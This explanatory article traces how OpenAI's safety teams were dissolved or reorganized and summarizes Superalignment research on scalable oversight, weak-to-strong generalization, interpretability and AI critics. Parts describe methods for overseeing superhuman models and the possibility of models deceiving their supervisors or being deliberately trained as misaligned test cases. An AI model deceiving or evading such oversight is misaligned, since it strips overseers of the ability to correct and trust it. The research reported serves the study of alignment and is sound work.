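# The dissolution of safety teams at frontier AI labs and where their researchers went

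## What safety teams at AI labs do, and what can be lost when one closes

Since 2024 OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, has closed or broken up several teams that worked on the risks of advanced AI. In May 2024 it disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI far smarter than themselves. That October it closed its AGI Readiness team, a group of policy advisers. The Mission Alignment team, a small group whose job was to promote the company's stated mission, lasted from 2024 to early 2026. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks such as help with biological or cyber attacks. OpenAI denies this. Most members of these teams kept working in AI, either elsewhere in OpenAI or for other employers, which raises the question of what is lost when a team closes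 if its members are still doing research.

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI's stated goal is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Capabilities work aims mainly to make AI systems more powerful or useful. Alignment research tries to make them reliably do what people intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. The two overlap. For instance, training a model on people's judgments of its answers makes it both better behaved and easier to sell.

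### What the teams produce

"Safety" covers several different jobs. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, described them in court in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. His list included a safety systems team for guardrails and evaluations, the Preparedness team, an alignment team, a team that writes the specification of how models should behave, and other teams that investigate. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that about 200 people in total worked on safety.

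The effect of closing a safety team depends on what the team produces. Alignment researchers develop methods and publish many of them. The Superalignment team did this kind of work, as do most researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model and why it gives its outputs. Testers of dangerous capabilities measure whether a model could, for example, help someone build a bioweapon or break into a network. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework made the Preparedness team responsible for researching, evaluating, monitoring and forecasting such risks, and for reporting regularly to an internal Safety Advisory Group. Safeguards staff, who at OpenAI work in the larger Safety Systems organization, build protections into products that people already use. Policy teams such as AGI Readiness produce advice, much of it for executives and never published.

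OpenAI also divided the work by how far off the danger was. McKay, in *OpenAI Outlines “Preparedness Framework” to Systematically Track and Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, described Safety Systems as handling misuse of current models, Preparedness as handling dangers at the frontier, and Superalignment as handling superintelligent models that did not yet exist. A company can hardly do without safety work on current models, since a chatbot with broken guardrails embarrasses it within hours. Outsiders don't notice when a policy memo goes unwritten, and customers aren't waiting for research on superhuman AI, so one would expect the teams furthest from the product to be the most likely to close. Superalignment and AGI Readiness both fit that expectation, although two cases at one company are weak evidence for a general rule.

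### Four events that headlines run together

Reports that a lab has "lost" or "axed" a safety team can refer to any of four things. Members may resign, as Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the leaders of Superalignment, did in May 2024. The lab may reassign them. It may put the whole team under a different manager, often one with a wider brief. Or the work itself may stop. These can happen together or separately, and only the last necessarily means that work is lost.

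OpenAI reorganized its safety teams twice within weeks in the summer of 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that in July the company merged safety and research under a new vice president while its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. A dispute followed over the Preparedness team, which had assessed catastrophic risks from models. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, subject by subject, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job, though the headline of Dent (2026), *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, could easily suggest layoffs. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team, moved to work on AI that improves itself.

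An OpenAI spokesperson told the outlet, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and pointed to research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides agree that different people are now responsible for different risks, but they disagree about whether those people still make up a team. Dissolution is best defined as the end of a team as a unit with its own lead and remit, whether its members leave or take other jobs in the company. By this definition, a dissolution can leave every task covered, and people who favor placing safety specialists inside the teams that build models think it can even improve the work.

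Whether a function has stopped is the hardest of these to establish from outside. When lawyers at the Musk trial raised the closure of the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, Kolter answered that other teams were doing some of that research. That is probably accurate, but it leaves open which parts no team took over.

### What can leave with a person, and what cannot

Institutional knowledge is what an organization can do because of its people's experience, habits, tools, records and authority. Most of it is unpublished, but published methods are the natural place to start because they are the easiest part to transfer.

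On June 6, 2024, a few weeks after the Superalignment team's leaders resigned, nine OpenAI researchers released *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024), which still credited the work to the "Superalignment Interpretability team". They trained a second network to break a language model's internal activity into a very large number of units, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each unit corresponds to a concept that a person can recognize. Many units in such networks go permanently silent, which is a known problem. In the team's experiments, up to 90% did so without countermeasures, but with two fixes only 7% did, even in the largest network, which had 16 million units. The paper and code are public, so other researchers can still use the method however OpenAI reorganizes its teams.

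Tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have but haven't written down, is harder to preserve. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described it with the phrase "we can know more than we can tell". *Hivemind* (2026), a paper on knowledge sharing in organizations, gives as examples the reasons behind old design decisions, the memory of past failures and a team's conventions. When employees don't share such knowledge, it is mostly because they are busy and don't know which colleague would benefit, rather than because they are hoarding it.

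A research paper can leave out many of the details needed to rebuild the system it describes. In 2020, in one of its best-known early alignment results, OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes an outside team's effort to rebuild that system from scratch and lists more than 20 details that mattered. One concerned padding, the filler that brings texts to equal length. Programmers commonly use the same symbol for filler and for "end of text", and a model trained that way often never learns to stop writing. Another was a typo in the original paper, where the formula for setting some starting weights lacked a square root. The team could see the error by checking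 OpenAI's code, which was public, as was the data. When a lab publishes only a paper, such details are known only to the people who did the work. If those people move to a new employer, their knowledge goes with them, and if they stay but the company assigns them other work, it falls out of use.

Code and tools usually belong to the company, so researchers who leave may have to rebuild them. Anthropic's interpretability researchers had an internal tool called Garcon for reading and altering the activity inside large models. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reports that the tool was only about 1,000 lines long and that the team used it for essentially all its interpretability work. Its developers called it "very tied" to Anthropic's own model code and infrastructure. Neel Nanda, one of its co-authors, later left Anthropic and tried independent research. He was so frustrated by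 the free tools available that he wrote a new one, TransformerLens. In the library's notes, he credits Garcon's interface as a heavy influence on its core features.

Researchers who leave a lab lose access to its models and computing power, which they cannot recreate at home. Gao and colleagues trained their largest network on the internal activity of GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship, over 40 billion tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). The public could use GPT-4 but could not inspect its internal activity. OpenAI released the finished networks for GPT-2 small, an old and openly available model, but for GPT-4 it released only a viewer for browsing the results. A researcher who left OpenAI could repeat the method on an open model, but would have to join another company with a frontier model to study one.

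The authority to delay a launch belongs to a position, so researchers cannot take it with them when they leave. In 2024 the Sun Journal carried an account from three anonymous insiders, who said that members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to rush a new testing protocol for GPT-4o to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. Under the rules in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends to the company's leaders whether a model is safe enough to deploy, so the testers do not formally make that decision. Kolter's committee sits above them and can request delays. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter declined to say whether it had ever done so. Six months later, he said in court that it had formally requested a delay twice.

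The formal power to delay a model has survived at least one reorganization. In early August 2026, days after the reported end of the Preparedness team, OpenAI slowed development of its model Astra because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company's preparedness framework required the slowdown. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI has not said who made the decision, so it is hard to tell how much people from the old team influenced it. Someone also has to argue for using the power to delay, and an organization can keep that power while dispersing the people who would make the argument.

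### How OpenAI staff came to found Anthropic

Researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 would have found it much harder to replace their access to frontier models without an earlier departure from the company. On December 29, 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" for a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. In the same announcement, OpenAI put research, product and safety under one executive, Mira Murati, to promote their "integration", so the idea of merging safety into other work there dates back to at least 2020.

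Readers of a web forum tracked departures from OpenAI in a thread called *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, using social media posts and LinkedIn profiles. Their list soon grew to include Jack Clark, Chris Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and several others. According to a later comment, about 90% of the people discussed there were at Anthropic, the company Amodei launched in 2021 with his sister, Daniela Amodei. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) reported $124 million in initial funding.

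This was the first large move of safety researchers from one lab to another, though the group also included people who had worked on capabilities. Daniela Amodei had been vice president of safety and policy, according to Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*. Dario Amodei had helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that made OpenAI well known. This mix of experience is part of why Anthropic could train its own large models, and why by 2024 a safety researcher leaving OpenAI could find another frontier lab where former colleagues already worked.

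Reports differ on how many former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship* counted the two Amodeis and nine others, while the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* counted seven in total. The higher count most likely includes early staff whom the other does not treat as founders. The founders' reasons for leaving are also unclear. Gizmodo attributed the split to disagreement over safety, while OpenAI's notice mentioned shared goals and wished the founders well.

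### The evidence and its traps

Most of what outsiders know about these teams comes from company statements, leaks, personal announcements and the author lists of papers. Companies word their statements carefully. "A handful" in 2020 may have been correct at the time, but it was a poor guide to what followed. Reporters who distrust such statements can also make mistakes. The Next Web published its first account of the Preparedness change without asking OpenAI for comment, and later conceded that it should have asked.

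Leaks reveal things that no company would announce. Three anonymous insiders can describe the pressure before a launch, but they cannot show how many of their colleagues saw it the same way. A leaked document can also mislead. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, 738 of about 770 employees signed a letter asking for his return. Gizmodo looked for departed safety researchers in a copy with 702 names and noted who was missing, though it acknowledged that they might have signed later. About 68 employees were missing from that copy and 36 of them later signed, so an employee whose name was missing was slightly more likely than not to have signed later.

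Repeated claims can also be mistaken for independent evidence. Nolan noted that much of the "OpenAI Files", a long dossier that two watchdog groups published in 2025, had already appeared in the press. A claim that appears in both the dossier and an older article still has only one source.

People's own announcements of where they are going are reliable when written but quickly go out of date, so a count based on them can place researchers at labs they have since left. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, announced a move to Anthropic in 2024. The forum post *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic* later needed an update because Schulman had left Anthropic for the startup Thinking Machines.

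Author lists seem more reliable, since they record who did the work, but they lag behind events, and no fixed rule determines who is included. The June 2024 paper on GPT-4 lists Sutskever and Leike among its nine authors, though Willison (2024), in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, noticed that both had left OpenAI within the previous month. OpenAI's own post about the research, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), names four authors and puts the two former leaders in the acknowledgments.

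The Musk trial added sworn testimony, which is rarer and carries a penalty for lying. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she left at the end of 2024 after the company disbanded two safety teams, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. But witnesses answer lawyers' questions, and the lawyers on both sides had reasons to ask about some closures and not others.

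## The Superalignment team's plan and research, July 2023 to spring 2024

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced the Superalignment team on July 5, 2023, in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), and led it together. Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist, made the team's work his main research focus. Leike already ran the company's alignment team. He had joined in early 2021 after four years at DeepMind, where he worked on training AI from human feedback, according to the podcast interview *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023). AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), citing a tweet by Leike, reported that most of the old alignment team joined the new one. Superalignment was therefore largely an existing group with a more senior co-leader and a harder goal.

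The team's goal was to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", by mid-2027. Sutskever and Leike thought superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people, could arrive within the decade. They focused on it rather than on AGI because they didn't know how fast the technology would develop and preferred to prepare for the harder case. They counted convincing other machine learning and safety researchers that they had solved the problem as part of solving it.

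The announcement is best known for its pledge of computing power. OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. The pledge was based on what the company had secured by July 2023, however much it bought later. OpenAI did not explicitly reserve the compute for the Superalignment team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. Later accounts often omitted these details. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, for instance, described a pledge of 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources "to the team".

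Even on the narrow reading, the promise was large, and Leike tweeted that 20% "is not a small amount". But the company gave no total and no schedule, so outsiders could not check whether it was keeping the promise. About six people familiar with the team's work later told Fortune (2024) that the company never kept it.

### A plan to automate alignment research

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. Sutskever and Leike expected the method to fail for systems much smarter than their overseers. If a model writes a million lines of intricate code, human reviewers can't tell whether it is safe to run, so they can't reward the model for writing safe code.

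The team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that could do the team's own job. OpenAI would then use vast amounts of compute to run that research at a scale no human team could match. The automated researchers would work out how to align somewhat smarter systems, which would help align smarter ones still. The plan was appealing because people would have to align only the first system themselves, and its abilities would not far exceed their own.

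To align that first system, the team needed a way to train it on tasks that people cannot grade. It planned to have other AI systems help people with the grading, an approach called scalable oversight, and to study generalization, or how a model extends what it learned on tasks people can grade to tasks they can't. The team would then validate the result by automatically searching the model's behavior and internal workings for problems. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

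The Superalignment plan centered on automating alignment research. According to AIwire, this had been one of three pillars of the earlier OpenAI alignment team's approach, alongside human feedback and AI assistance for human evaluators.

One worry about the plan is that the first automated researcher has to be trustworthy before anyone can rely on its help. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the team's first paper, adopted the plan and listed its assumptions. After their initial training on text, models would be intelligent but would have no long-term goals of their own, and so would not be deceiving anyone. Progress would be gradual enough to leave time for somewhat superhuman models to finish the work. The gap between supervisor and model might have to be no more than about 10,000-fold in effective compute. The researchers wrote that they did not think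 these assumptions were necessarily valid by default.

In July the team planned for its first automated researcher to be "roughly human-level", but by December Burns and colleagues expected it to be superhuman in important respects. If they were right, human grading would already be unreliable at the first step, and the team would need another way to train the automated researcher. Their experiments addressed this problem.

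### Weak-to-strong generalization

Superhuman models did not exist in 2023, so nobody could study how people would supervise them. Burns and colleagues instead used a small AI model in place of the human supervisor and tested whether it could usefully supervise a much larger model.

For each task, they first trained a small model on correct answers. This was the weak supervisor. It then labeled a fresh set of examples, making plenty of mistakes, and the researchers trained a large model, the student, on those flawed labels. For comparison they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. They called its score the strong ceiling. Their main measure was the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closed:

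Performance gap recovered = (student score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

If the supervisor scores 60, the ceiling is 90 and the student scores 75, the student has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 50%, of the gap. A student that only copied its supervisor would score 60 and recover none of it.

Collin Burns presented the work days before the paper came out, in a talk also titled *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), and said he had conflicting intuitions about what would happen. The training rewards the student for reproducing the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. But a large model has already learned a great deal from its initial training on text and may only need to find out which task it is supposed to do, in which case even a bad supervisor might be enough.

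The researchers used a series of models with the same general design and training data as GPT-4. The largest used about ten million times as much training compute as the smallest. The "GPT-2-level" supervisors in the paper were small models from this series, not GPT-2 itself. The team tested the models on 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct, as well as on chess puzzles and reward modeling. A reward model predicts which of two ChatGPT answers people will prefer, and RLHF uses these predictions in place of human judgment during training.

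Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, though the margins varied widely. On the language tasks, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap, according to the paper's introduction. In the detailed results, the median was lower, at about 25% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student.

In chess, students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the performance gap, while students only a little larger than their supervisors could recover more than 40%. For a given supervisor, a bigger student recovered less. Results improved when a small model taught a medium one, which then taught a larger one. This "bootstrapping" is a small-scale version of the team's larger plan, so it is a little discouraging that it brought only slight gains on the language tasks and none in reward modeling.

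Reward modeling had the worst results, with about 10% of the gap recovered and almost never more than 20%. It is also the task closest to how companies align their models. The researchers concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

#### Letting the student disagree

The best results came from a small change in what the student had to match. Normally its target on each example is the supervisor's label. Burns and colleagues added an "auxiliary confidence loss", which in effect mixes in the student's own opinion:

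Target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

If the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct and the student gives it 80%, the student's prediction is rounded to 1. For the largest students, the weight on this rounded prediction, α, rises to 0.75, so the training target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825. This target pushes the student's estimate up slightly, whereas the supervisor's label alone would have pulled it down toward 0.3. Because α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, the student learns mainly from the supervisor's labels at first and more from its own predictions later.

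On the language tasks, this raised the median recovery for the smallest supervisor and largest student from about 25% to nearly 80%. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the company's summary of the paper, put the resulting model's performance between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which is impressive given its GPT-2-level supervisor. Still, recovering 80% of a gap between scores of 60% and 90% would give a score of 84%, or 16 errors in every hundred answers.

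The method also did slightly worse than plain training when the student was not much larger than the supervisor, and it didn't work on ChatGPT preference data. Its rounding cutoff shifts so that exactly half of each batch counts as "correct", which makes sense only because the researchers had balanced their datasets that way. For reward modeling, they instead first trained the student on the text of the conversations, without telling it which answers people preferred, and this raised recovery by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Recovery reached 30–40% when they also stopped training at the best moment, but they called this "cheating" because they needed the correct answers to find that moment.

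#### How far the analogy holds

Burns and colleagues acknowledged differences between their experiment and the real problem. For example, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their errors, because they learn from human writing. GPT-4 had no comparable training in imitating small AI models, and larger student models copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller ones did.

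In a test described in an appendix, the researchers made copying easy by adding the supervisor's answer to every question and asking the student what it thought. Average recovery fell from around 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from around 80% to about 5% with the confidence loss. The test was extreme, since no real supervisor would write its answer into the question. But it suggests that the headline results depended heavily on the student being bad at imitation, which can't be assumed of a superhuman model.

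The student's performance also depended on the kind of errors in the weak labels. It averaged out errors that the researchers introduced at random and did much better than its labels, but when the errors followed an easily learned pattern, it mostly learned the pattern. Human errors surely follow some patterns, and nobody knew which of them a superhuman model would learn.

Another difference is that GPT-4's training text probably included versions of many of the language tasks, written by people who knew the answers. For the largest models, a prompt with five solved examples often worked about as well as further training, so this knowledge was not hard to bring out. There would be no such human examples of superhuman abilities. As a partial check, the team used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise a model that had learned from images without any labels. The student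 reached 64.2%, closing 41.5% of the gap between AlexNet and the 74.9% ceiling. The effect can therefore appear without human answers in the student's original training data, though recognizing objects in photographs is not a superhuman skill.

During Burns's talk, a listener raised what may be the most serious difficulty. The researchers knew how well the student did because they had the correct answers, but no one would have those for a superhuman model, so no one could calculate the gap recovered. Burns agreed that this was an important problem and suggested checking how many different ways of generalizing would fit the same training labels. If several fit and they disagreed, researchers should not trust the result. He left that mostly to future work.

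The paper was a good start on a question that earlier work had mostly approached through theory or toy problems, and it gave researchers something to measure. It did not give OpenAI a method for use on its own products. Burns and colleagues described their techniques as proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them.

### Interpretability and AI critics

The plan called for automated interpretability, which the people who would form the team had already tried. On May 9, 2023, two months before the launch, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, including Sutskever and Leike, published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to explain the individual units, or neurons, of the much smaller GPT-2. GPT-4 proposed a description of what each neuron responds to. The researchers then tested the description by using it to simulate the neuron's activity and comparing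 the simulation with its actual activity.

They did this for all 307,200 neurons. OpenAI's post of the same title reported that over 1,000 explanations, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, meaning each accounted for most of its neuron's strongest activity. The vast majority scored poorly, and the method worked less well on larger models, which are the ones that matter for safety.

Part of the trouble is that a single neuron may respond to many unrelated things. The team next tried sparse autoencoders, a kind of network that Gao and colleagues used to break GPT-4's activity into 16 million units. Those units still left out a good deal of what GPT-4 was using. When the researchers replaced some of GPT-4's internal activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, they estimated that GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

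They also found that the earlier scoring method could give high scores to explanations that were too broad. One unit responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an explanation that covered every use of "stop" still scored well. The problem got worse as the units became more specific.

For scalable oversight, the team trained AI critics. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. To get training data, the researchers paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and describe them. The contractors then rated several critiques of that code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it.

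CriticGPT caught substantially more of these planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers were from the pool of contractors OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience programming in Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that better reviewers could surely be found, so the result may not hold for the best programmers.

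The critics also invented bugs more often than people did. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than contractors alone and raised fewer false alarms than the model alone. For real ChatGPT errors, as opposed to planted ones, the paper's abstract reports that raters preferred model critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives the same figure for how often raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ordinary ChatGPT's. Unless the two figures happen to coincide, one description is wrong.

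The critic work drew on expertise that had moved between labs well before 2024. McAleese and colleagues described critique as the first step of recursive reward modeling, in which people train more capable AI by evaluating it with AI help. Leike had worked on that idea at DeepMind and brought it to OpenAI. He had left OpenAI by the time the paper came out, and a footnote by his name reads "Work done while at OpenAI".

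#### Papers that outlived the team

Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* (2024) reported the end of the team in mid-May 2024. Gao and colleagues' paper of June 6 and the CriticGPT paper of June 27 both credit a part of the Superalignment team that no longer existed. In July, OpenAI researchers published *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), on a closely related problem. They described a trade-off between how well a model solves grade-school math problems and how easily people can check its solutions, and proposed a way to reduce it.

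Of the team's main papers, only the one on weak-to-strong generalization came out during the ten months the team existed. Its publications peaked in June 2024, after OpenAI had closed it, because research takes time. Data collection for CriticGPT alone took several months. Papers that appear after a team closes may therefore come from earlier work, and do not show that anyone has started new work along the same lines.

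### The $10 million grant program

On December 14, 2023, the day it published its first paper, the team opened a $10 million grant program for outside researchers in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individuals. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs.

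The listed topics, including weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability and scalable oversight, followed the team's own agenda. Applicants did not need experience in alignment, because the team wanted to draw new people into the field. Applications closed on February 18, 2024, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline. Burns had told his audience that the team planned to give more than $2 million in prizes for work building on the paper and $7 million in grants, but OpenAI later moved the prize money into the grants.

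It is unclear how much of the $10 million came from OpenAI, whose announcement gives no breakdown. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's superalignment team has opened fast grants* wrote that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic venture. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the team's researchers, wrote on For Our Posterity's *Superalignment Fast Grants* page that he was excited to have made the program happen. The grants funded work on some of the team's agenda by people whom OpenAI did not employ and could not reassign.

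### What a departing member could take

Weak-to-strong generalization was probably the easiest of the team's projects to continue elsewhere. The code was public, and the basic experiment works with any two models as long as one is weaker than the other. Burns recommended it to academics partly because it needed little compute. The paper also lists methods that failed, including several standard ways to keep a model from fitting its training labels too closely. Researchers often leave such results unpublished, so others waste weeks rediscovering them.

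Repeating the main results, however, required OpenAI's graded series of models related to GPT-4, which was not public. The charts of the language results identify the 22 tasks only by shuffled numbers, for confidentiality, so outsiders cannot compare results task by task. CriticGPT depended on the starting model behind ChatGPT and on trained contractors. Salib, writing days after the team ended, argued that those who resigned were giving up perhaps their best chance to make progress.

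The team could also lose expertise when researchers moved to other work within OpenAI. Members of the team later presented the weak-to-strong paper to OpenAI's online forum. A biography on the page for OpenAI's *Virtual Event* describes Pavel Izmailov, one of the paper's lead authors, as formerly of Superalignment and now working on reasoning, where he still had OpenAI's models to work with.

Reward modeling was where the method worked worst and where a solution would have been most useful. It would also have been the hardest part for those who left OpenAI to continue, because the researchers had used the company's proprietary data on which ChatGPT answers people preferred. Former members could try new ideas on similar public data, but could not check whether those ideas closed the gap the team had found.

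## How the Superalignment team broke up, November 2023 to August 2024

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on November 17, 2023, when the Superalignment team was four and a half months old. The board's public reason was that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications" (Fortune, 2023). Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, was a director. He voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it.

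Almost the whole staff signed the letter asking for Altman's return, and Sutskever changed sides. According to an account that Slashdot excerpted in 2025, he pleaded with the other directors to reconsider once OpenAI looked as though it might collapse. Altman returned within days. Two members of Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan, later noted in a letter to Altman that three of the four directors who had voted against him had lost their seats. Sutskever, one of the three, remained an employee.

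It is still unclear how far the dispute was about safety. Helen Toner, another of the directors who lost their seats, said that Altman had misled the board about safety processes "on multiple occasions" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*, 2024). OpenAI told employees in a memo that the cause was "a breakdown in communication" (Engadget, *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access to its next AI model*, 2024). An investigation led by the board cleared Altman, who regained his board seat in March 2024. But Tech Brew noted that the investigation produced no written report, so outsiders can't tell what the investigators looked at.

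As an immediate result, the team lost Sutskever. People familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that after late November he had no access to that work and no part in directing it, contradicting some reports that he still led the team remotely. Leike ran it alone for the next six months. The same people thought Sutskever was the only member with enough standing in the company to win arguments over computing power, which soon became harder.

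### Dismissals and resignations in early 2024

William Saunders, a researcher on the team, left in early 2024. In April, The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* reported that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was on the team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had co-written the weak-to-strong paper and since moved to work on reasoning. The article relied on one person with knowledge of the matter, and its reporters could not establish what either man had leaked.

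Aschenbrenner gave his version that June on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. The alleged leak, he said, was a brainstorming document about safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. He had sent it to three outside researchers for feedback after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. When he pressed the company to say what was confidential, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. Aschenbrenner replied that the team had already announced a four-year planning horizon. That is a fair point, although the public announcement set a deadline for research, not quite a date for AGI.

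He believed the real trouble had started earlier, with a memo in which he called OpenAI's protection against foreign theft of its models and methods badly inadequate. He showed it to colleagues and some executives. After a serious security incident, he also sent it to a couple of board members, and the company gave him a formal warning for doing so. He said that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him this warning was why it was firing him over the document instead of warning him again. He also said a company lawyer had asked whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he did during the board crisis, when he was one of the few employees who didn't sign the letter calling for Altman's return.

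Most of this account comes from Aschenbrenner himself. OpenAI did not respond when Transformer asked for comment for its article *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, but a spokeswoman later told The New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his departure. Aschenbrenner did send an internal document outside the company, and he and OpenAI disagree about whether that was normal there. He conceded that he had "ruffled some feathers" and could have been more diplomatic.

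Daniel Kokotajlo quit the same month. He worked on governance, which at OpenAI meant studying how the company and the world should handle AGI, although he often appears in lists of people who left Superalignment. That August, he and Saunders wrote *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024) in support of a California bill on the most powerful AI models. They said they had joined OpenAI to help make its systems safe and had resigned because they no longer trusted it to develop them responsibly.

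### The end of the team in May

On Tuesday, May 14, Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI after almost a decade, and said he was confident that the company would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Leike followed immediately with a post reading "I resigned" (Fortune, 2024). He gave his reasons on Friday, the day after his last day at work. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, and that the disagreement had reached "a breaking point". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes him as saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He asked the remaining employees to change the company's culture and told them he was counting on them.

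About 25 people were still on the team. According to Kahn, OpenAI told them it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported that OpenAI said it was redistributing the team's work. The Decoder, however, reported that OpenAI co-founder John Schulman would replace Leike as head of Superalignment. The likeliest way to reconcile these reports is that Schulman took charge of alignment research, but without a separate team under that name.

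Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike over the weekend, thanking him and agreeing that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They wanted a "very tight feedback loop", with rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities", and said it was fine if meeting the company's safety bar delayed a release. Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on controlling future ones. Superalignment was created to do that theoretical work, though spending the safety budget on testing instead may be defensible.

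On May 28 OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee of its board and gave it 90 days to make recommendations (Fortune, 2024). Its members included Altman, the executive responsible for the safety decisions the committee was reviewing.

### The dispute over computing power

Leike's most concrete complaint was about computing power. He wrote that in recent months the team had been "sailing against the wind", that it was sometimes "struggling for compute", and that the research was getting harder to do (CNN, 2024).

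Kahn's sources, about half a dozen people who spoke anonymously, said OpenAI's leaders set a compute budget every quarter, and researchers who needed more between budget meetings could ask for extra "flex" capacity. They said the team's regular budget was far below 20% of what the company had secured, and that executives routinely turned down its flex requests. According to the sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, while chief technology officer Mira Murati and others helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn. One source said the shortage had kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

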